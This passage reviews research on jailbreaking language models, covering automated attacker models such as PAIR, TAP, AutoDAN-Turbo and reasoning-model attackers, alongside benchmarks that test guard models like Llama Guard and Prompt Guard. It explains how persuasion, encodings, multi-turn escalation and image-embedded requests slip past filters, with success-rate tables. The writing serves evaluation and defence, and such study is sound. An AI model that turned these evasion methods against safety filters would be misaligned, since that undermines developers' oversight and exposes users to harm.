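Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B scored low, usually well below the rates in the original papers. One reason was that many jailbreaks made the answers worse. To separate ability from willingness, the researchers used Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. A jailbreak can't make Dolphin more willing, so any change in its score must come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's marks on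 171 harmless multiple-choice questions. Jailbreaks that disguise a request in an unusual encoding seemed especially damaging to answer quality.

PAP was an exception. Souly and colleagues found it and PAIR the most effective of the attacks, although PAP had been one of the weakest in HarmBench. The two tests used different requests, target models and scoring, and Souly's may also have used better-written prompts. PAP keeps the request in ordinary language, which may be why the models' answers stayed useful.

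An attacker who tried all the jailbreaks and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models, so low average scores don't mean that the models were safe.

### Renewing the test prompts

The 2024 scores are for models that developers have since replaced. The attacks also become less effective over time, because developers can train new models to refuse published prompts. Souly and colleagues suspected that this had happened with GCG, which still worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. Testing a new model on a fixed set of old prompts can therefore make it look safer than it is.

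*Jailbreak Distillation* describes a way to replace the prompts without starting again. The method takes HarmBench's 200 standard requests and runs several attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. It then keeps the prompts that work on the most models and uses them to test other models. Researchers can add new attacks or models as they appear and run the program again.

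Prompts selected in this way succeeded in 81.8% of cases on average across ten other models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests and 27.4% for the same requests with old DAN prompts. The selected prompts left out more than a fifth of the 200 requests, but a version that covered all of them still reached 80.3%. Prompts picked at random from the pool reached 53.1%, so selection accounted for more than a third of the 81.8%. That figure is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure how often a typical attack works. A common set of prompts also doesn't show how well a model would resist an attacker who searches for its particular weaknesses.

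PAP also did well here, succeeding in 69.9% of cases. In HarmBench, it averaged 13.9% on the same 200 requests with the same number of techniques. The two rates still aren't comparable, because the target models, the paraphraser and the judge had all changed.

### Grading beyond success or failure

Researchers still have no common standard for scoring jailbreaks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, notes that researchers grade some attacks from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 but often reduce the grades to success or failure. Zeng and colleagues had done this with PAP by counting only a 5 as a success.

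Several newer methods keep more detail. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) has separate classes for answers that miss the subject and answers that contain only fragments of what the attacker wanted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes JADES, which splits a request into weighted questions. For the cake recipe, the ingredients might count for 40%, the quantities for 30% and the baking instructions for 30%. An answer with all the ingredients, no quantities and half of the baking instructions would score 55%. Splitting the request makes it harder for a long, confident answer to score well without containing the recipe.

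Hossain and colleagues grade the attack prompt instead of the answer. Their score combines how closely the prompt keeps the meaning of the original request with how harmful a classifier rates it. This could help operators of input filters find the prompts their filters are most likely to miss, but a high score doesn't show that any model would answer them.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for reporting four results separately instead of combining them into one score, however finely graded: how far the model complied, how severe the possible harm is, how many tokens and how much time the attack used, and how much the result depends on the settings. It also proposes plotting the number of requests on which the attack succeeds against the number of attempts, to show whether a model that resists single attempts also resists repeated ones.

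## Language models as attackers, October 2023 to 2026

GCG and the first AutoDAN change a text piece by piece and keep the changes that make the target more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In October 2023, the same month as AutoDAN, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack in which a second language model writes a whole prompt, reads the target's reply and tries to improve it.

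An attacker language model needs only black-box access to its target. The older searches need the target's internal probabilities to tell which refusals were close to compliance, but a language model can learn from the wording of a refusal. If a service that forbids chocolate cake recipes replies that it can't help with baking but can discuss the history of cocoa, the attacker model has learned which related topics are allowed.

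### PAIR and TAP

Chao and colleagues called their attack PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. The attacker model receives instructions that state the harmful goal and proposes a prompt. The target answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the answer and the verdict and revises the prompt. The attacker keeps the full history of its attempts, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

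In the July 2024 version of the experiments, PAIR ran 30 of these exchanges per request, with up to three prompts in each. The attacker's instructions were to use role-play, a logical appeal or an appeal to authority. The last two came from Zeng and colleagues' persuasion taxonomy. The table gives the results on 100 harmful requests.

| Target | Success rate | Average prompts per success |
|---|---|---|
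| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 14 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests with Vicuna and used about 256,000 queries for each. PAIR's prompts are readable, so a perplexity filter lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only to 81%, while GCG's fell to 3%.

Much of PAIR's success came from trying varied prompts rather than revising them. Jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second round, and longer exchanges added little. The success rates may be too low because the judge model, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a check on 100 answers. It also wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers.

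*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) added branches to this loop. In its attack, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. After the target answers the rest, the program keeps only the highest-scoring prompts and branches again from those.

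TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4, with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 38 queries for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP without each of its additions to PAIR. Without branching, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full version's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries, making it easier for a company that monitors its accounts to notice.

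### AutoDAN-Turbo's library of strategies

PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built an attack that keeps what it learns. Whenever one prompt scores higher than another, a summariser model describes what the better prompt did differently and names that strategy. The program stores the strategy in a library, indexed by the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When a target later gives a similar reply, the program retrieves the strategies that helped before, and the attacker model can use, combine or develop them.

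The researchers gave the program no list of strategies, but it rediscovered part of the persuasion taxonomy. One strategy it found combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. This overlap is not very surprising, because the attacker models had learned from human writing, which is full of such appeals.

The main result is a success rate of 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo, with Llama-3-70B as the attacker, 400 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The average across eight models was 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for the next-best attack, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies written by people. However, the answers were often of limited use, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming.

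Before the test, AutoDAN-Turbo had also practised on the same 400 requests for five rounds. This seems to have mattered little, because the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections. The target model mattered much more. A version with a smaller attacker model succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, 37% against Llama-2-7B and 2% against Claude 2.1.

Liu and colleagues also list HarmBench's results for the older attacks. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 was 43% and PAIR's was 39%, a much smaller gap than in TAP's own paper.

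AutoDAN-Turbo shares its name, readable prompts and two authors, Xiaogeng Liu and Chaowei Xiao, with the first AutoDAN, but little else. Unlike the earlier genetic algorithm, it needs no handwritten starting prompt and needs access only to the target's replies.

### Reasoning models in conversation

PAIR and TAP send the target isolated prompts. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had the attacker hold a conversation instead, so it could begin with harmless questions and escalate. The attackers were four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received instructions and one harmful goal, then talked to the target for ten turns without human help. The researchers tested nine targets on 70 requests.

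Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. A score of 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 of the replies themselves, and their average ratings agreed closely with the judges'.

The study's best-known figure, an overall success rate of 97.14%, means that 68 of the 70 requests produced at least one reply that scored 5. Each request was tested on 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten replies in each, for a total of 360 replies. Individual replies seldom scored 5. Across the seven categories of request, the share that did ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

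The rates for individual targets are more informative, and the table shows them for seven of the nine targets. Each rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers obtained a 5.

| Target | Requests with a score of 5 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

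When the researchers sent the requests directly, without an attacker, even DeepSeek-V3 scored 5 on only about 4% of them. The conversations therefore made a large difference for most targets, but Claude 4 Sonnet complied with just two requests.

The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a score of 5 from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

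Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning is essential to the attack. As a control, they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on some of the requests, and only 4 of 900 replies scored 5. But the control's average harm score was 0.89, higher than the 0.55 for the reasoning model Qwen3 235B, so reasoning may help but is clearly not enough by itself.

The researchers also warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking other models' safety training. Four attackers are too few to establish such a trend, and in the tests some developers' safety training withstood the attack far better than others'.

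In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 replies scored 5. The researchers did not measure whether it made the target less helpful. They also suggested using the judge models as an output filter but expected this to be too slow and expensive. A two-stage filter like the one for Claude Opus 5 would reduce that cost.

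### What an attack now costs

Chao and colleagues found that a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds, cost about three cents in model fees and needed no graphics processor. GCG took 1.8 hours on a high-end one. AutoDAN-Turbo takes much more preparation, since its five practice rounds allow up to 300,000 attempts, but others can reuse the finished library of strategies. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking Llama-2-7B. Without further learning, attacks using it succeeded against Gemini Pro 48% of the time with Llama-2-7B as the attacker and 64% with Llama-3-70B.

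The attacker model can be small. A later update to the 2024 survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes billion-parameter attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, that succeeded against much larger models.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. This is true of running an attack that someone else has prepared, but their experiment shows that preparing one still takes skill. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work. The attacking models succeeded only with longer instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing and did not publish. The models mostly used tactics suggested in those instructions.

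Safety training can also hinder a model used as an attacker. GPT-3.5 was the least effective of the three attacker models that Chao and colleagues tried, possibly because of its safety training, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation once it had obtained a harmful answer. A person running an attack can avoid this problem by choosing an open model with weak safety training. Against a closed service, the remaining obstacles are filters and account monitoring.

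### Training defences on the attacker's output

Developers can use the same loop to generate realistic attacks easily. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, wanted more varied attacks because TAP relied heavily on role-play. They ran six TAP searches in parallel, each with a different persona, such as a student or a doctor, and two attack strategies.

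On 50 AdvBench requests, this raised the success rate against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B from 58% to 97%, with Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker. Adding strategies to TAP without any personas raised the rate by 35 percentage points. Running six searches instead of one could also raise it, since six plain TAP searches, if independent, would together succeed on more than 99% of requests (1 − 0.42⁶). The personas mainly increased the number of different working prompts, which a developer needs for training.

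Morasso and colleagues also tested every prompt from these searches, including the unsuccessful ones, on two guard models. Llama Guard 3 let through 55% of the prompts written by Llama 3.3 70B. Among the prompts that had worked on GPT-OSS, it let through 96%, so the guard's failures were correlated with the model's.

The researchers then used 300 successful prompts to train three small chat models to refuse. On a fixed test set, the share of harmful prompts that the models rejected (recall) rose from 26–36% to 96–100%. The reported precision implies that the models also rejected about 3–6% of harmless prompts. Morasso and colleagues attribute the extra false positives to training on harmful examples alone and recommend adding harmless ones.

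In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) did this for a guard model and let the attacker improve along with the guard. Their attacker expands its pool of strategies by collecting published ones, combining existing ones and revising those that fail. A new strategy joins the pool only if it works on a test model. If a disguised prompt fails, the attacker adds another strategy to it.

The table compares this attacker with the older ones on four models from 2026. Each attack could send up to 60 prompts per HarmBench request, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

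| Target | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | DARWIN's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 75% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47% | 66% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 49% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 11% | 78% |

These results come from the new attack's developers, and the limit of 60 prompts may have lowered the score of AutoDAN-Turbo, which was allowed up to 150 attempts per request in its original test. Still, the new attack succeeded on most requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted the older attacks almost completely.

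To train the guard, the program has the attacker disguise each labelled prompt until the guard misclassifies it. The guard then trains on the original and disguised prompts, both with the correct label. The program also disguises harmless prompts so that the guard can't treat the disguise itself as evidence of harm. For example, a request for a scone recipe might be wrapped in the same elaborate story as a prohibited request.

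DARWIN's finished guard flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks. The next-best guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, flagged 89.0%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 69.5%. DARWIN's guard passed nearly all ordinary harmless prompts, but it wrongly flagged 20% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, compared with 41% for YuFeng-XGuard.

Qi and colleagues also trained a version without the disguised harmless prompts. It caught more harmful prompts but let through only 59% of the sensitive but harmless ones.

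### Attackers the defence has not seen

High recall on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a defence will withstand a new search. Morasso and colleagues attacked their retrained models again with the same method. In one test with Granite 3.3 8B as both attacker and target, the success rate fell from 100% to 34%, and the attack needed about five times as many queries. But Llama 3.1 8B, whose recall had also risen to at least 0.96, resisted the attack only slightly better than before. These tests favoured the defence, because the models had trained on prompts from the same kind of attacker.

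Qi and colleagues excluded some families of attack from the guard's training. When the guard trained against an attacker whose pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies, the success rate of the excluded families fell from 54% to 26%. With a pool fixed at 50 strategies, it fell only to 49%. Training against an evolving attacker therefore improved the guard's defence against unfamiliar attacks, though about a quarter of them still succeeded. An attack tuned to the finished guard would be a harder test.

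Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, also trained defenders against evolving attackers, but they retrained the chat model itself instead of a separate guard. DARWIN's attacker was new to these defenders, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against every released version.

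## Guard models tested against automated attacks, December 2023 to 2026

DARWIN's developers trained their own guard model, but many are free to download. Meta introduced Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba have since released similar models. From 2024, researchers tested such guards against the automated attacks that had worked on chat models. Their results differ widely, sometimes even for the same guard and attack.

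### From a written policy to a decision

Developers start with a written policy that lists the kinds of harm the guard should stop. Llama Guard's policy covers violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activities. The developers then collect prompts and answers, label each one according to the policy and train a language model to reproduce the labels. Meta trained the first Llama Guard from its Llama 2 model and treated classifying prompts and classifying answers as separate tasks. The guard labels a text as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the category of harm. A company with a different policy can often write it into the guard's instructions without retraining the model.

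OpenAI's online moderation service has a similar policy. Some kinds of harm are rare in ordinary traffic, so OpenAI adds real messages from its own services to the training data and creates artificial examples for the rarest categories.

The guard's judgement then has to become a decision to pass or block. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, describe a guard whose steps are easy to follow. It uses an ordinary language model without retraining it. The model receives a list of harmful categories, some example prompts with scores, and the user's prompt, which it has to grade for harmfulness from 0 to 9. The program ignores the digit that the model would write and instead averages over the probabilities of all ten:

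harm score = Σ digit × P(digit)

Take a prompt that hints at the forbidden chocolate cake. If the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 20%, the harm score is 7.1. The program also has the model grade how harmless the prompt is, and combines the two scores:

combined score = ½ × harm + ½ × (9 − harmlessness)

With a harmlessness score of 3.1, the combined score is 6.5. The company chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks every prompt that scores above it. The filter would block this prompt at a threshold of 6 but not at 7. The lower threshold would stop more attacks, but it would also block a cookery teacher's honest question that scored 6.2.

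### Harmful content and the form of an attack

OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard check text for harmful content, whether or not it contains a jailbreak. Prompt Guard, which Meta released in July 2024, checks whether a prompt has the form of an attack. Meta trained it on a large collection of attacks to sort prompts into jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. It has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, so it needs very little computing power.

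An AutoDAN prompt should set off both kinds of filter, because it contains the harmful request in plain words and the text around it is derived from DAN, which was widely known long before Prompt Guard's release. A PAP should get past Prompt Guard, because it has the same form as many honest messages. A content filter has a better chance of catching a PAP if the rewritten request still mentions its subject, or if the filter also checks the answer.

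The most direct evidence on PAP comes from the test by Zhao and colleagues, in which Llama Guard 3 detected at most 18% of the successful persuasive prompts for any model. The larger filter comparisons described below did not include PAP, but they offer some indirect evidence because some of the attacks in them resemble it.

### Ten attacks and six filters

Xin and colleagues published their comparison in December 2025. They merged five collections of harmful requests, removed those that overlapped in meaning and paired each of the remaining 417 with a harmless request on the same topic. They then ran ten attacks on five open models and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every attack on every model.

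The researchers tested six filters, most of them on both prompts and answers. Three were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. The fourth, InjecGuard, is a small model like Prompt Guard, with extra training to reduce false positives. The fifth, GradSafe, checks only prompts, by examining the gradients they produce in an open model. The sixth was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the researchers asked whether a text was harmful.

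The table gives AutoDAN's results on four of the open models. The first column of figures shows how often the attack succeeded without a filter, and the other columns show each filter's pass rate.

| Model | Success, no filter | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 37% | 13% | 0% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 38% | 9% | 0% | 45% | 12% | 0% |
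| Llama-2-7B | 17% | 57% | 35% | 2% | 30% | 57% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 45% | 28% | 0% | 42% | 93% | 3% |

With Mistral, which complied almost every time, the attack succeeded against the model and Llama Guard together in 11% to 13% of cases.

Xin and colleagues suggest that pass rates are higher for the two Llama models because jailbreaks that succeed on them are stealthier. A simpler explanation is that these models usually refused, so most passes were failed attacks with nothing in the answer to flag. OpenAI's service flagged only 2% of Llama-3.1's answers, compared with 47% of Mistral's.

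AutoDAN's prompts were hard to detect despite their plain wording. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the harmful requests without a jailbreak, but only 61% to 76% of the AutoDAN prompts. For OpenAI's service, the rate fell from 77% to between 38% and 54%. AutoDAN's search isn't designed to avoid filters, so the lower detection rates were a side effect. The long, mostly harmless text around the request may make the whole prompt look less harmful.

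Checking the answers made up for part of this loss. With Mistral, Llama Guard missed 33% of the prompts and 19% of the answers. If those failures had been independent, 6% of cases would have passed both checks, but 13% did, so the failures were correlated, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found for other layered safeguards.

The output filter helped most against attacks that disguise the request, because the answer is often still readable. CodeChameleon, which hides an encoded request inside a programming task, succeeded on 71% of requests with GPT-4o. OpenAI's service flagged 10% of the prompts but 59% of the answers, and Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers.

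### How much the filters' success proves

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one of the six filters they tested can detect nearly any given attack in their study, and that filters currently have the advantage over attacks. This is good evidence that success rates against unfiltered models overstate the danger to filtered systems, but weaker evidence that any particular filter is adequate, because a company has to choose its filters before it knows which attacks it will face. The detection result is also easy to achieve because one of the six filters, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless prompt as well.

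Without Prompt Guard, most of the support for the claim comes from o3. With the two GPT models, o3 let through no more than 6% of the cases for any attack. The table shows the drawbacks, along with the results for harmful and harmless requests without a jailbreak. The times cover both the input and the output check.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Time per case |
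|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.7 s |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |

The paper's text gives some of these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is more plausible for a reasoning model. Each case also cost about one cent with o3, or $9,600 per million cases. That may be acceptable for a second check on suspicious messages but is expensive for all traffic.

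Many false positives were historical or medical questions containing words such as "bomb", "suicide" or "Nazi party". Whether some of them should count as false positives is debatable. The "harmless" set included a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely and one for a description of how two school shooters had planned their attack, and a cautious company might want to block both. The false-positive rates are also probably higher than they would be for ordinary traffic, because every harmless request in the set is close to a harmful topic.

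Prompt Guard's 100% may partly reflect how Xin and colleagues used it. They added its jailbreak and prompt injection scores together and flagged a text if the sum reached 0.99. Meta recommends the model especially for third-party content, such as retrieved web pages, where any instruction is suspicious. A user's prompt normally consists of instructions, so the injection score may have caused ordinary requests to be flagged.

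The study also does not show how well the filters would stop a determined attacker. Xin and colleagues used the attacks' standard code, which searches for prompts that defeat the model and ignores any filter. Attacks adapted to a filter can do much better. The researchers' budget was also too small for large numbers of attempts on the closed models.

### The same filters in other tests

In the survey of guardrails by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard had one of the lower false positive rates among 13 guardrail set-ups on 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. But it missed far more attacks. The table shows the pass rates of five input filters for attacks on Llama-3-8B. The attack LLM-Fuzzer makes variations on handwritten jailbreaks, and DrAttack splits the request into innocent-looking pieces. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are guard models, and GuardReasoner reasons step by step before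 deciding.

| Input filter | AutoDAN | LLM-Fuzzer | TAP | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 42% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama Guard | 48% | 68% | 46% | 84% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 0% | 6% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner | 1% | 2% | 7% | 36% |

Prompt Guard's results fit a filter that detects the form of an attack. It caught every variation on a handwritten jailbreak, but hardly any of the prompts that TAP had written from scratch. PAP also writes each prompt from scratch in ordinary English, so Prompt Guard would probably miss most PAPs as well. WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught nearly all of the TAP prompts, but they may not do as well against PAPs, because PAP rewrites the harmful request itself, while TAP often surrounds it with role-play.

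*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later renamed *JailbreakRadar*) found the same division. It tested 17 attacks on eight models, using 160 questions and eight defences. Prompt Guard cut success rates to about zero for nearly all attacks that start from a handwritten jailbreak, a group that includes AutoDAN. TAP, which doesn't start from one, succeeded on 59% of questions with Prompt Guard and 64% without a defence.

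These success rates look high partly because the models answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. The questions covered political activities and unauthorised professional advice as well as violence and crime.

Chu and colleagues also measured the share of attack prompts that got past each defence. For GPTFuzz, which varies handwritten jailbreaks much as LLM-Fuzzer does, the share was 87% for OpenAI's moderation service and 2% for Prompt Guard. It was 71% for the original Llama Guard, 54% for Llama Guard 2 and 32% for Llama Guard 3, so results for "Llama Guard" depend heavily on the version. Wang and colleagues used the original. Xin and colleagues describe the original but link to version 3, so their better results may come from the newer model.

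Results differ across the three studies on how well Prompt Guard detects AutoDAN. Xin and colleagues found that the attack got past Prompt Guard in 0% to 2% of cases, and Wang and colleagues found that it did so in 42%, while Chu and colleagues found that Prompt Guard stopped it almost completely. The length of the search may be one reason, since Chu and colleagues allowed 50 steps and Wang and colleagues allowed 500. AutoDAN seldom succeeds against Llama-3-8B, so most of the searches against that model would have used all 500 steps, and the prompts may have drifted further from the original DAN text. How each group turned Prompt Guard's scores into a decision may also matter.

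When Chu and colleagues used all eight defences together, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 70% to zero. DrAttack still succeeded on 34% of questions, TAP on 19% and PAIR on 17%. The researchers compared the defences only by bypass and success rates, so the results don't show how many harmless prompts the eight would block together, which might be a large share.

### Delay, and checks on the answer

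Wang and colleagues measured delay and false positives as well as security. Input filters such as Prompt Guard and Llama Guard added almost no delay, and some saved time on attacks because the chat model didn't generate an answer. Output filters have to wait for the answer. GuardReasoner gave the best protection but took the longest when checking prompts, because it writes out its reasoning. Most other guardrails added no more than half a second.

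Checking the answer together with the prompt reduced false positives. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts that look harmful when it had only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also had the answer. A question about a dangerous subject is easier to judge when the answer covers only the subject's history.

The pass rates for output filters in this study are not comparable with those for input filters. For every output filter, the pass rate equals the attack success rate, so it evidently counts only harmful answers that got through. Llama Guard's pass rate against AutoDAN was 48% on prompts and 2% on answers. The lower figure does not show an improvement, because AutoDAN succeeded against Llama-3-8B on only 2% of requests without any filter.

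Wang and colleagues also combined their measurements into one score, and Prompt Guard ranked first even though it let through 60% of attacks on average. The score weights five measures equally, including delay and memory use, so a small, fast filter can rank first with mediocre protection.

GuardReasoner lowered the average success rate of the nine attacks on Llama-3-8B from 23.7% to 13.5%. Most of the remainder came from X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation and revise it in response to the target's replies. X-Teaming succeeded on 91% of requests without a guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner checking the prompts. The average for the other eight attacks fell from 15% to 4%.

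Xin and colleagues had found conversations much easier to detect. Crescendo, an attack that escalates from innocent questions, succeeded on 43% of requests with GPT-4o, but Llama Guard let through only 4% of cases. The difference may be partly because X-Teaming ran against the guarded system and could change its approach when the filter blocked it.

### Prompts that no benchmark contains

Developers can train a guard model on the same public prompt collections that researchers later use to test it. To measure the effect, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The table shows the share of prompts that each of six models classified correctly.

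| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard had the best result on public prompts but scored 57 points lower on new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data, but acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts were also different in that many gave a harmful request a professional setting, such as corporate security work or academic research. The guards misclassified 97% of the prompts with a business setting and 77% of those with a research setting, compared with 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly blunt requests.

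Like PAPs, these professional settings give a respectable reason for the request, so the results suggest that many guard models would struggle with PAPs. An important difference is that Young wrote the prompts to sound legitimate but did not test whether a chat model would give a harmful answer to any of them. In one example, the new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many honest people would ask that question, so letting such a prompt through may be correct.

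The sizes of the drops are also hard to compare, because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public set also included hundreds of ordinary conversations. A guard that rarely flags anything scores better on the public set because it gets those conversations right. The larger Llama Guard 3 model flagged only 22% of the harmful prompts overall, so most of its 26-point drop comes from the change in proportions. Qwen3Guard flagged 82% of the harmful prompts overall, so its drop reflects worse performance on the new prompts. With only 145 new prompts, each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points.

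Llama Guard's 22% is far below the 96% that Xin and colleagues measured for plain harmful requests. The two studies may have tested different versions of the model. Their prompts also differed, since 700 of the 800 harmful prompts in Young's public set were jailbreaks shared online. Many such texts set up a character or a list of rules, and some may contain no harmful request until the user adds one. A content filter would find little harmful content in these, but a filter that looks for the form of an attack could still recognise them.

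Young recommends choosing guards by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts, not by their overall accuracy. A poor guard can rank well by this measure. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but it was right only about half the time on either set of prompts, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Accuracy on new prompts, together with the false positive rate, would be a better guide.

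Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it: NVIDIA's Nemotron guard in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Occasionally the answer contained harmful text that the guard should have blocked. Both guards were built from general language models, and some prompts apparently triggered the earlier behaviour. In a company's system, the program running the guard would normally use only its verdict, so the user wouldn't receive this text. But a program that expects "safe" or "unsafe" still needs a rule for any other output, and the cautious choice is to block.

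Wang and colleagues tested guard models for a similar failure with 203 prompt injections and did not find it. The guards still classified every prompt, but they detected only a modest share of the injections.

### Refusals by the guard and refusals by the model

The chat model refuses many requests itself, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a guard is working. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the guard's refusals from the chat model's in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Counting the fixed messages returned for blocked prompts gives the number of guard refusals, and a judge model can find the chat model's refusals among the remaining answers.

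The researchers used WildGuard to screen prompts for two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in encoded form. With one model and one encoding, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34 of the rest. WildGuard therefore accounted for 45% of the 62 refusals. Across both models and two encodings, its share was 41% to 45%.

When the researchers instead placed the request in an image, the guard's share fell to zero. WildGuard checks only text, so it received a harmless placeholder and passed everything. In a test with unencoded requests, it blocked all 100 as text and none as images. It didn't flag any harmless images either, which confirms that it couldn't read them. A guard model that also processes images blocked 99 of the 100 requests in each form.

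The gap matters most when the chat model has weak safety training. Against Mistral's Pixtral-12B, requests in images succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that could process images.

In a third set-up, the researchers gave the guard the original request instead of the encoded prompt, which raised the guard's share to 99%. It blocked 98 of the 100, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48% when the guard received what the attacker had sent. A real filter never has the original request, but Zhang and colleagues found that one published defence's code uses a single field for both texts, and that four other test programs have the same flaw. Anyone who reuses such code can unknowingly make a filter look much better than it is.

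Even the 45% may overstate what the guard adds, because the guard acts first and is credited with blocking prompts that the model would have refused. In an extreme case from Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard blocked 58% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-8B, but the attack's success rate stayed at 2%. To find out what a guard adds, a company has to compare the system's harmful answers with and without the guard.

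### One hundred attacks in a million messages

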